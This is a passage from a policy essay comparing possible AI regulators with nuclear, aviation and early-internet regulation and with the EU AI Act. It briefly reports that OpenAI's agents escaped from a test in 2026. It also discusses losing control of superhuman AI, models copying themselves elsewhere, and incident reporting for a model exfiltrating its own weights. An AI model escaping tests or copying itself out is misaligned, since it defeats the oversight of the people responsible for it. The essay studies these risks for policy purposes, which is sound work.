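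The NRC limits radiation doses to 50 millisieverts a year for workers and 1 for members of the public. (Americans get about 3 a year from natural sources.) It also requires licensees to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, even when it is already below the limit. ALARA is based on the assumption that any extra radiation adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to the dose. If so, no dose is completely safe, and cost is the only reason to stop reducing exposure.

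### Did regulation stop the industry?

There is good evidence that regulation made American reactors more expensive. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites a count showing that the number of official guides on acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. The changes often applied to plants already under construction, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work.

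The broadest study of costs is by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), two of whom worked for the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power. They collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. American reactors under construction during the Three Mile Island accident typically cost 2.8 times as much as those finished before it, and took 2.2 times as long to build.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary of the study, concludes that nuclear power has no built-in tendency to get more expensive. The figures in the table exclude interest. Pielke takes them from this study and, for China, from later work.

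| Country | Earlier cost per kilowatt (2010 dollars) | Later cost per kilowatt (2010 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $1,000 (1960s) | Up to nearly $11,000 (finished after the 1979 accident) |
| Japan | $1,300–2,400 (most started by the late 1970s) | $2,200–5,700 (started from the 1980s to 2004) |
| South Korea | About $3,500 (started 1972) | $1,762–2,061 (started 2008–2013) |
| China | About $5,180 (started 1987) | About $1,300 (most recent) |

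South Korea and China have nuclear regulators too, so the table doesn't show that having one makes reactors unaffordable. South Korea's reactors all belong to a single utility, which built the same design many times, while American utilities bought dozens of designs from four competing suppliers. China replaced imported parts with domestic ones at about half the price. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that China had more than 30 reactors under construction in 2025.

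In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), whose earlier work the study had criticised, objected that it left out interest, a large expense when construction takes a decade. They also pointed out that the South Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility and that nobody independent had audited them. Without South Korea, they argued, almost every country in the study had rising costs from the 1970s onwards. This weakens the claim that costs needn't rise. But including interest might make regulation look worse, because rules that delay construction also increase the interest bill.

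Koomey and colleagues also noted that 40 per cent of American reactor cancellations came before Three Mile Island, so the accident and the rules that followed it can't explain the earlier cancellations. Demand for electricity was changing, and nuclear power faced growing competition from other sources.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, looked at what the money went on. They first measured how costs changed with experience, using the standard formula

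*C* ∝ *x*<sup>−*b*</sup>, learning rate = 1 − 2<sup>−*b*</sup>,

where *C* is the cost of a plant and *x* is the total capacity built so far. For most technologies the learning rate is positive, because costs fall as companies gain experience. For American reactors it was −115 per cent, so each doubling of capacity multiplied the cost by 2.15. Costs rose even when companies built the same reactor design again. In three of the four designs the team examined, the first plant was the cheapest.

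Indirect costs, such as engineering services and supervision, caused 72 per cent of the increase between 1976 and 1987. New safety rules and the redesigns they required were only part of this; temporary buildings, payroll taxes and poor planning also contributed. A survey from the period found that skilled workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mostly because of management problems such as missing tools and overcrowded work areas.

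The team also tried to separate the causes of rising costs for the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in. They attributed about 30 per cent of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and procedures interfering with construction, another 30 per cent or so to research and design changes, and the remaining 40 per cent to work getting less efficient for other reasons. The containment building made up only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost, so these shares may not hold for the whole plant. Even for this building, safety rules probably accounted for more than 30 per cent of the increase, because engineers made some of the design changes for safety reasons.

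Regulation was therefore a major cause of the industry's decline but not the only one. It seems to have done the most damage when the rules changed during construction. The industry seems to have had other problems too. The two reactors completed at Vogtle in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost about $35 billion, against an early estimate of $14 billion, and the Energy Department blamed unfinished designs, late and faulty parts and inexperienced workers. The second reactor cost less than the first.

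### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power to society. In May 2025 President Trump went much further with an executive order requiring a complete revision of the agency's rules. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives the deadline for the final rules as November 2026, 18 months after the order. The order also criticized ALARA, saying it could force plants to protect people from radiation below natural levels, according to the American Institute of Physics.

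In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping ALARA. The dose limits would stay the same, but plants would have to take stricter precautions as workers' exposure approached them. The agency's chairman said it was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). The worry is that doses will rise towards the limits. Experts disagree about the change. The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* mentions a 2025 Idaho National Laboratory report that recommended abolishing ALARA and raising the limits as well, while others warned against loosening protection.

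The NRC also proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) called possibly the most consequential in a generation. In October it finalised a rule that lets companies support their applications with approvals that the Energy Department or the Department of War gave earlier to demonstration reactors. The NRC must still judge each commercial plant's safety. But the Energy Department's job includes promoting nuclear power, so the rule brings back a little of the arrangement that Congress ended in 1974.

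### Too close to the industry, or too cautious

The 737 MAX illustrates one argument against safety regimes, regulatory capture, because the FAA came to depend on Boeing's staff. The decline of nuclear power illustrates the opposite argument, which critics also make about the FDA, that fear of blame makes a regulator keep tightening the rules.

A small change to Shavell's model can represent both problems. Society wants to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Suppose the regulator instead minimises

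*w* · *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*,

where *w* is the weight it gives to the industry's costs. A captured regulator has a *w* above 1, and one that fears only accidents has a *w* close to 0. If spending *x* million dollars on care leaves an expected harm of 100/*x* million, the regulator will require spending of 10/√*w* million:

| Regulator ($ million) | *w* | Spending on care | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
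|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captured | 4 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Balanced | 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Cautious | 1/4 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Fears almost nothing but accidents | 1/100 | 100 | 1 | 101 |

The captured regulator requires $5 million of care, which a firm would choose on its own if it expected to pay for only a quarter of the harm it caused. The regulator adds nothing in that case. The cautious regulator does no worse than the captured one, but the cost of caution keeps growing as *w* approaches zero, and with these numbers extreme caution is much more expensive than capture.

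A captured regulator can be worse than none, because people rely on its approval. Airlines bought the 737 MAX and passengers boarded it partly because the FAA had certified it. But without the FAA, Boeing would have checked all of its own work instead of some of it. Other bodies could also act when the FAA didn't. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the plane before the United States did, and Congress obtained about 600,000 pages of records. The best protection against capture is probably several bodies that don't depend on one another, including an independent investigator.

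Excessive caution isn't inevitable either. The FAA gets blamed for crashes at least as much as the NRC gets blamed for accidents, yet it never regulated so heavily that airlines stopped flying. Millions of passengers would notice if flights disappeared, but few people noticed when a reactor wasn't built and a coal plant ran in its place. Those missing reactors may have led to a very large number of deaths from air pollution. In 2013 the NASA scientists Kharecha and Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million such deaths.

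Legislators can also require a regulator to weigh costs. ALARA includes the word "reasonably", and in 1975 the NRC defined it with a dollar limit for radioactive releases from reactors. Plants had to add equipment only if it reduced the public's exposure at a cost below $1,000 per person-rem, a unit equal to 10 millisieverts received by one person. Some critics reply that "reasonable" is flexible, and that if nuclear power became cheaper, regulators would conclude that the industry could afford more precautions. A fixed dollar limit prevents that, provided it covers all the rules. The ADVANCE Act addresses the same problem through the agency's mission, but Congress passed it 45 years after Three Mile Island.

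For AI, capture looks like the bigger danger at first, because the industry is concentrated and users would complain if a regulator delayed a popular model. That could change quickly after a serious accident, as it did for reactors in 1979.

### What AI lacks

An AI regulator could copy the FAA's structure fairly easily. It could approve a model's design, inspect the company that runs it and leave accident investigations to a separate body. Deciding what standards a model must meet would be harder.

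Engineers know what load a wing must hold and how to apply it, but frontier models have no agreed safety tests. Multiplying failure rates also works poorly for these models, because it assumes that failures are independent. If a company uses a second copy of a model to check the first, both may make the same mistake. Different models may also share mistakes if they learned from similar data.

Aviation also has more than a century of crashes to learn from, and most of its rules improved as a result. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, note that Congress created the FAA in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. Like Carpenter and Ezell, they warn that the worst AI disaster might not allow recovery. They have in mind losing control of a system more intelligent than people. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of this outcome.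 But a smaller disaster, such as an attack on a power grid, would leave investigators plenty to learn from.

Reactors are a closer match to AI, because regulators had to plan for severe accidents before any had happened. A major government study in 1975 put the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per year of operation. Less than four years later, part of the core at Three Mile Island melted, when American commercial reactors had run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years. One accident can't prove the estimate wrong, but it is a reason for caution when calculating the risk of something that has never occurred. The calculation would be even harder for AI, because engineers understand the physics of a reactor much better than anyone understands the inside of a large model.

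Mark and Scher suggest that AI rules, like reactor rules, should also require safeguards that limit the damage when something goes wrong. A developer might have to keep a dangerous model disconnected from outside networks and make it hard for the model to copy itself elsewhere. They also worry that American agencies write rules too slowly to keep up with AI. The NRC's experience supports this concern. At one point in 2026, with its 18-month deadline approaching, it had finalised 5 of 27 planned rules.

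### The safety case

If nobody can write a complete list of tests in advance, a regulator can ask the company for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Nuclear plants in Britain and elsewhere need one. Britain also made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

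The company begins with an overall claim and breaks it into smaller ones until it can support each with evidence. An AI developer might claim that its next model won't help anyone make a biological weapon, and support this by arguing that the model lacks the necessary knowledge. The evidence would be test results, along with reasons to believe that the testers had brought out everything the model could do. Once models have that knowledge, the developer would instead have to argue that its safeguards stop the model from answering, and show that skilled attackers had failed to get around them. A reviewer can reject the whole case by finding one essential claim that the evidence doesn't support.

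Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes asking developers for a safety case before a large training run begins. The safety case would describe the abilities they expect, how they will protect the model from theft and what tests they plan. Regulators might later gain the power to refuse permission, as they can for rocket launches and some biological experiments. The proposal would cover the period before release, which FDA-style approval before sale misses. But developers would have to predict a model's abilities before it exists, and Belfield notes that people often discover them only after training.

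Safety cases also give companies a good deal of control, because the company chooses the argument and gathers the evidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had recently completed a safety case for it, which the official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they left many of the hazards they identified unresolved. Nobody who checked their work stopped it. An AI regulator that relied on safety cases would need staff who could spot a bad argument about a model they hadn't built, and the authority to reject it.

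## The internet: a deliberate choice not to build a regime

Opponents of an AI regulator cite the internet more than any other case. In the 1990s the American government decided not to create an agency to oversee the new technology, even though it could carry fraud, pornography and stolen data into any home. Nobody needed government approval to open a website or launch a new service. American companies went on to build most of the world's largest internet businesses.

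### The decisions of 1996 and 1997

The first decision was about when online services could be sued for content they carried. In 1991 a federal judge ruled that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it had carried without reading, much as a bookshop is not liable for every book on its shelves. Four years later a New York court treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher, because Prodigy removed some offensive posts and so acted as an editor. A company that moderated its message boards therefore faced more legal risk than one that ignored them.

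Congress reversed the Prodigy ruling in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and the service may take posts down without becoming responsible for the ones it leaves up. The protection doesn't cover federal crimes, copyright or anything the company writes itself. Another part of the act made it a crime to show indecent material to children online. The Supreme Court struck that part down in June 1997 because it restricted too much speech between adults, but Section 230 remained in force.

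Five days after that ruling, the White House published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which called for the private sector to lead and for governments to avoid "undue restrictions" on online trade. It warned that regulations were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted", especially if written for a particular technology. The law-firm newsletter *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997) reports that Ira Magaziner, the adviser who directed the work, described the Framework as a commitment by government not to act. President Clinton told federal agencies to follow the Framework's principles.

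The Framework did leave room for action against fraud and for laws to protect competition, privacy and intellectual property. It also treated electronic payments as a special case. Officials were to monitor payment experiments one by one, and the government might later have to step in to keep payment systems safe.

### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, turned this approach into a general doctrine. *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2014) argued that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, that society should deal with problems as they appear, and that anyone who wants to restrict a technology in advance should have to justify it. The phrase "permissionless innovation" comes from Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers. *Permissionless innovation does not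 mean "no contracts required"* (Manne, 2014) acknowledged that Cerf had private obstacles in mind rather than government ones.

The internet supports this doctrine well. In 1997 nobody could have written a sensible approval test for Google, Wikipedia or YouTube, because none of them existed. A regulator would have written rules to suit the services of the day, with help from the companies that ran them. Two students with a new search engine could not have paid for years of review. If officials had rejected such products, the public would never have known what it had lost. Thierer points out that this had already happened once, when the network was closed to business until about 1990. An MIT handbook from 1982 warned students that using it for commercial profit was "both anti-social and illegal".

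The government did license one kind of internet software in the 1990s, and the results support Thierer's argument. Export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon, so American companies gave foreign customers browsers with deliberately weak keys. The government relaxed the rules in 2000. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many secure websites, including some run by the US government, into using the old weak keys.

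Thierer allows an exception when someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and in an interview with Jared Meyer he gave a new drug as an example. But elsewhere in the book he says officials should not restrict new technologies without "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothetical, harm". Laboratory results showing that a model could help make a weapon might pass the first test but could not pass the second, which requires harm that has already happened. In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (Technology Liberation Front, 2017), Thierer conceded that neither side of the debate had a widely shared definition of technological harm.

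### Early versions of the AI dispute

In 2018 a computing magazine asked whether governments should regulate AI. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, answered yes in Communications of the ACM's *Point*, but wanted rules for applications and none for research. He proposed five:

- Nobody should turn AI into a weapon.
- An AI system must obey the laws that apply to its human operator, who can't escape blame by saying "the AI did it".
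- It must disclose that it is not human.
- It must not keep or reveal confidential information without permission.
- It must not make existing bias worse.

Thierer and his colleague Andrea O'Sullivan replied in Communications of the ACM's *Counterpoint* that permissionless innovation should govern most AI. They used driverless cars to show the harm caution could do. Human drivers killed about 40,000 Americans in 2016, and a Mercatus model estimated that a regulatory delay of 5 per cent would cause 15,500 extra deaths, and one of 25 per cent 112,400. This applies the argument about delayed medicines to software, and it depends on the cars turning out to be much safer than human drivers, which Etzioni also expected.

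Both sides opposed a dedicated regulator. Etzioni thought a single AI agency would probably be unworkable and wanted existing agencies to apply his rules. Thierer and O'Sullivan described the system America already had in roughly the same way. Both sides also made an exception for the worst cases. Etzioni wanted to ban autonomous weapons, and Thierer and O'Sullivan accepted that "killer robots" or other existential threats might need controls.

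In 2018, research was still fairly easy to separate from applications. Frontier models blur the distinction, because a company's researchers can train a system that is dangerous before anyone applies it.

The libertarian magazine Reason held a similar debate in May 2023. Bailey, in *Debate*, argued for regulation and the economist Robin Hanson argued against it. Hanson accepted that AIs should face the rules that people face in the same roles, so that an AI without enough expertise could not give medical advice, for example. He gave four reasons for not going further:

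1. AI is basically mathematics and software, which governments mostly leave alone unless it controls something dangerous, such as a plane or a bank.
2. Companies test and monitor software more closely than most products, because doing so is cheap.
3. Software that goes wrong mainly hurts the firm that sells it and that firm's customers, whereas regulation works best when it protects third parties.
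4. Regulators need a clear idea of how things typically fail, and nobody had one for future AI.

The first point describes how governments behave, as Katja Grace also noticed, but it doesn't show that they are right to behave that way. The fourth point was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Hanson compared losing control of an AI to a military coup, which nobody can do much to prevent long before knowing what the military will look like. Investigators have had at least one real failure to study since OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in 2026. Hanson also thought human-level AI was probably many decades away, which looks much less likely after three years of rapid progress.

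Bailey did not really answer any of this. His article called for a ban on governments using facial recognition to track people. He and Hanson could both be right, since a limit on what the police do with AI places no duty on the companies that develop it.

### Did light rules make American companies successful?

Thierer and O'Sullivan credit the policy choices of the 1990s with producing America's leading technology companies, and say that more cautious countries, particularly in Europe, lost talent to more open ones.

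The timing fits only loosely, because Amazon, Yahoo and eBay all started before Section 230 became law. They didn't have a regulator then either, though. The network opened to business at about the same time as the first easy-to-use browsers appeared and home computers became cheap, so it is hard to tell how much of the boom came from lifting the ban on commercial use. That ban was a condition of using a government-funded research network, not a safety rule, and we can infer little from its removal about the cost of safety rules.

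Europe was less strict than the comparison suggests. It had a data protection law from 1995, but a 2000 directive protected websites from liability for users' posts unless the sites knew about illegal material and left it up. Its best-known internet law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect only in 2018, long after Google and Facebook came to dominate their markets.

American companies had other advantages. They could raise far more venture capital than European ones. A new website could reach about 270 million Americans in one language, under one currency and one set of federal laws. The European Union had more people in 1997, but they were spread across 15 countries with 11 official languages.

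Canada and China help to separate these explanations, because they show that light rules were neither enough to create internet giants nor strictly necessary. Canada's communications regulator announced in 1999 that it would not regulate the internet, yet the country produced no equivalent of Google. It had a small market next to a very large one, and its websites lacked the full protection of Section 230. China licensed internet companies and censored them heavily but still produced Alibaba and Tencent, helped by an enormous market that was largely closed to foreign rivals.

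There is better evidence that particular rules reduce the number of new products. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following months. The study did not measure the law's benefits for privacy.

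Light rules probably helped American companies, most clearly through Section 230. Wikipedia and YouTube could hardly have checked every contribution for libel. But nobody has shown how much of America's lead came from the law and how much from money, market size and an early start.

### Who paid for the mistakes

Permissionless innovation relies on courts to deal with harm afterwards, but Section 230 blocked many of those lawsuits. In 1995 an anonymous prankster posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. The posts gave the phone number of a Seattle man, Kenneth Zeran, who received many abusive calls and death threats. He complained to America Online, but new posts kept appearing. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected the company even though it knew about the posts. Zeran never found out who wrote them, so he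 had nobody else to sue.

In Shavell's terms, this reduced the chance of a successful lawsuit against the platform to zero, and no regulator took the place of lawsuits. AI companies may not get the same protection, because a model writes its own answers instead of passing on what someone else wrote. Section 230's two original sponsors have said that it doesn't cover generative AI, but courts haven't settled the question. If they are right, AI without a regulator would still face more legal pressure than the early internet did. Thierer and O'Sullivan also wanted to rely on the courts, but they recommended expanding immunity for companies whose products other people misuse.

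Insecure software has often hurt people who never bought it. In October 2016 a program called Mirai took over many internet-connected cameras and home routers, often ones still set to their factory passwords. Attackers used them to flood a company that directed internet traffic, which made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for hours. Most of the cameras' owners probably noticed nothing, and the manufacturers had little reason to care. Hanson thought software rarely caused this kind of harm to third parties. In his book two years before the attack, Thierer had presented connected devices as a great opportunity and argued that calls for controls, including on security grounds, might endanger it.

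California passed a law against shared factory passwords in 2018, and it took effect in 2020. Thierer could fairly call this a success for his approach. The harm appeared, people understood it, and legislators wrote a narrow rule that cost little.

Rules on children and social media took much longer. In 1998 Congress required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13, but the law did little for teenagers. Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in 2006. Seventeen years later, in 2023, Utah became the first state to require parental consent for teenagers' social media accounts. A federal bill on children's online safety passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended.

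The courts caused some of this delay by blocking several laws meant to protect children, starting with the indecency rules of 1996. They have since become more willing to allow such laws, and in June 2026 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of Ohio's limits on minors' use of social media. Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt, in *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment In Sixth Circuit's Ohio Social Media Ruling* (2026), attributes the ruling to a moral panic and argues that the evidence of harm is much more mixed than the judges suggested. If he is right, the delay did less harm than it appears to have done. But if social media did serious damage, a law passed in 2023 came too late to protect people who had already grown up.

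### Can the government license speech?

American opponents of a regime also cite the First Amendment. It makes it very hard for officials to require approval before someone speaks, and software sometimes counts as speech.

The leading case challenged the encryption rules. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department refused to let him share the program or the paper describing it. In May 1999 a panel of a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein. It held that the licensing system burdened scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards (Ninth Circuit 1999).

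The ruling has no legal force because the court withdrew it that September so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government settled before they could decide. Rozenshtein (2024) explains in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that other courts still followed much of the ruling's reasoning. But the panel had protected only source code, the version of a program that people write and read, and did not decide whether the ones and zeros that a computer runs are speech.

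This matters for AI because a trained model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that even experts cannot read. Rozenshtein compares them to machine instructions and concludes that the First Amendment does not generally protect their distribution. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, disagrees, arguing that a language model's weights encode a large collection of human writing that its developers selected, much as an editor selects articles. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would behave differently from one trained on MSNBC. Digital photographs are also unreadable as raw numbers, but the law still protects them.

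Rozenshtein seems to have the better argument about weights that only a machine uses, but a court could avoid the issue by looking at what models produce. In 2025, the Florida judge in the Character.AI case was "not prepared" to say that a chatbot's output was speech, and the case settled. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs*, thinks much of such output is clearly speech.

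Even if the First Amendment covers AI models, it would not rule out every licensing law. Mark and Scher argue that a licensing regime could survive if it set clear standards, decided applications promptly, allowed appeals to the courts and required the government to justify each refusal. Such a regime would avoid the main faults of the encryption rules. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, their publisher calls the analysis a starting point because it falls outside the team's expertise.

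Two of these conditions would be hard for an "FDA for AI" to meet. Without agreed safety tests, a regulator would struggle to write clear standards. The government would also have to prove that a model was dangerous, whereas drug companies have to prove that their products are safe. Mark and Scher expect that the conditions wouldn't apply if a court saw safety tests as limits on what a model does, such as copying itself elsewhere, rather than what it says. A test for bioweapon instructions would be harder to describe that way.

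Disclosure laws are lighter, but they can raise First Amendment problems too, because they force companies to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out the three standards a court might apply:

| Standard | Typical use | What the law must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate what someone says | Narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; laws rarely survive |
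| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech, such as advertising | Directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures by businesses | Reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws survive |

Elon Musk's xAI has challenged a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, but he applied the middle standard of free-speech review and said xAI might still win. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit. A broad ruling in its favour could also threaten California's safety disclosure law, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The Knight Institute, which litigates for free expression, filed a brief supporting transparency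 laws, according to its page on *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than opinions about harm. That is awkward for safety laws, because the public usually most needs to know how dangerous a company thinks its model might be.

The constitutional argument affects how Congress or a state could write a law. It doesn't show that AI is safe enough to go without one, and it doesn't apply in Europe or Britain.

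### Mistakes that can be fixed later

Courts do sometimes let the government block publication if it can show that the damage would be direct, immediate and irreparable. In 1979 a federal judge used this exception to stop a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher admit that no clear precedent extends the exception to speculative risks like those of advanced AI.

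Whether harm can be repaired also matters for policy. Suppose 100 new online products would each be worth $20 million a year, and reviewing them would delay each by a year. The delay costs society $2 billion. Five of the products turn out to be harmful, and each does $50 million of damage a year until someone stops it. If that takes *t* years, the cost of waiting is

5 × $50 million × *t* = $250 million × *t*.

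Waiting is better for anything up to eight years, even if the review would have caught all five. The internet mostly worked like this. It had many visible failures, few of them disastrous, so companies and legislators could learn from them.

Suppose instead that one of the 100 products has a 1 in 10 chance of doing $100 billion of damage in a day. Waiting has an expected cost of $10 billion, and *t* no longer matters, because stopping the product the next day would undo none of the damage. A review with a one in four chance of catching the problem would save an expected $2.5 billion, more than the delay costs.

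Thierer could reply that the 1 in 10 chance is invented, and that people who fear a technology always say its harms are irreversible. If the chance were 1 in 100, the same review would save only $250 million and would not be worth the delay. But if a regulator could pick out the ten products most likely to include the dangerous one and review only those, the delay would cost $200 million, and the review would be worthwhile.

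In 1997 nobody could have picked those ten, because any student might have built the next important website. Frontier models come from a few companies that spend enormous sums on computing power, so a regulator would at least know where to look first. But most AI products built on those models still resemble the websites of 1997, and the case for letting people try them without permission is about as strong as it was then.

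## The European Union's AI Act, and Britain's decision to wait

The European Union has regulated AI more tightly than America regulated the early internet. Its AI Act, which became law in August 2024, is the most developed general safety regime for AI in the world. Britain, which had left the EU by then, decided not to create its own regime yet.

### A product-safety law

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and based it on the rules it already used for toys, lifts and medical devices. Under those rules, a law sets general safety requirements and private standards bodies work out the technical details. Regulators presume that a manufacturer who follows the standards is obeying the law. Manufacturers usually check their own products, but have to hire an independent body to check some of the more dangerous ones.

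For AI, the Act sorts uses by risk:

- It bans a few practices outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour or manipulating people in harmful ways.
- It treats other uses as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants, marks exams, assesses borrowers or helps to run a power grid. AI that acts as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a lift, can also count.
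- Chatbots must tell people they are not human, and deepfakes must carry a label.
- Spam filters, video games and most other AI face no new duties.

A company selling software to screen job applicants must manage the software's risks, use suitable training data, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the results. Before the sale, it must check the software against these requirements and document the result, a process called a conformity assessment. The company usually does this itself, and no official has to approve the software, so even the high-risk rules are lighter than those for approving a new drug.

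ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when the bill was already well advanced. It did not fit this scheme because it had no single use, so legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models. Late in 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted these duties and preferred codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties, partly to protect young European developers such as France's Mistral. They lost most of that argument, and every developer of a general-purpose model must now document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

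### The compute threshold

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that they could do harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which puts it over the threshold. One with 70 billion weights and the same data needs 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which doesn't. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

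Developers can calculate this figure before training starts, and they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. But the figure is a poor measure of danger. Developers keep getting better results from the same amount of training, and the figure doesn't count the computing a model does when it answers, which can also improve its results. The Commission can therefore add a model that falls below the threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it is harmless.

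The Commission can also change the number, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within a few months. The number is therefore much easier to update than Europe's earlier rules on genetically modified organisms, which could be changed only by passing a new law.

The Act also covers models that change after release. Under Commission guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the developer's duties for the modification if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Modifications that use less compute can still be dangerous, but the rule doesn't cover them.

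### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

The Act gives little detail on how a developer should assess systemic risk. Thirteen independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to supply it, which the Commission published in July 2025 after taking comments from nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

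The Code's safety chapter covers four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the developer works out how the harm might happen, tests the model and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It compares the result with a limit it set beforehand, and may release the model only if every risk is acceptable. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer can show that the model is similar to one already known to be safe, or can't find anyone qualified.

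The developer then sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. This is close to a safety case, but the developer sets its own risk limit as well as making the argument. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder to loosen when a profitable model fails a test, but the Code sets no maximum level of risk for all developers.

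Developers must also report serious incidents, within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights elsewhere. The public sees much less than the AI Office does, because developers have to publish summaries of their safety documents only when the summaries are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

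Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

### Who enforces the rules

The AI Office can demand documents, test models and order a company to reduce a risk. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, notes that it can also make a developer withdraw a model from the European market.

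For a developer with sales of €20 billion, the full fine of 3 per cent is €600 million. Skipping a precaution that costs €30 million would lose such a company money on average if the chance of paying that fine were above 5 per cent. That chance depends on how many people are checking. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants active enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

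National authorities supervise most other uses of AI, and many governments were slow to prepare. Gao cites a European Parliament briefing which found that only 8 of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025.

The AI Office is also less independent than most safety regulators. It is part of the Commission, which negotiates trade with the United States, and President Trump has threatened the EU over its fines on American technology companies. Fining OpenAI could easily start a trade dispute.

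### The "digital omnibus" and the delay

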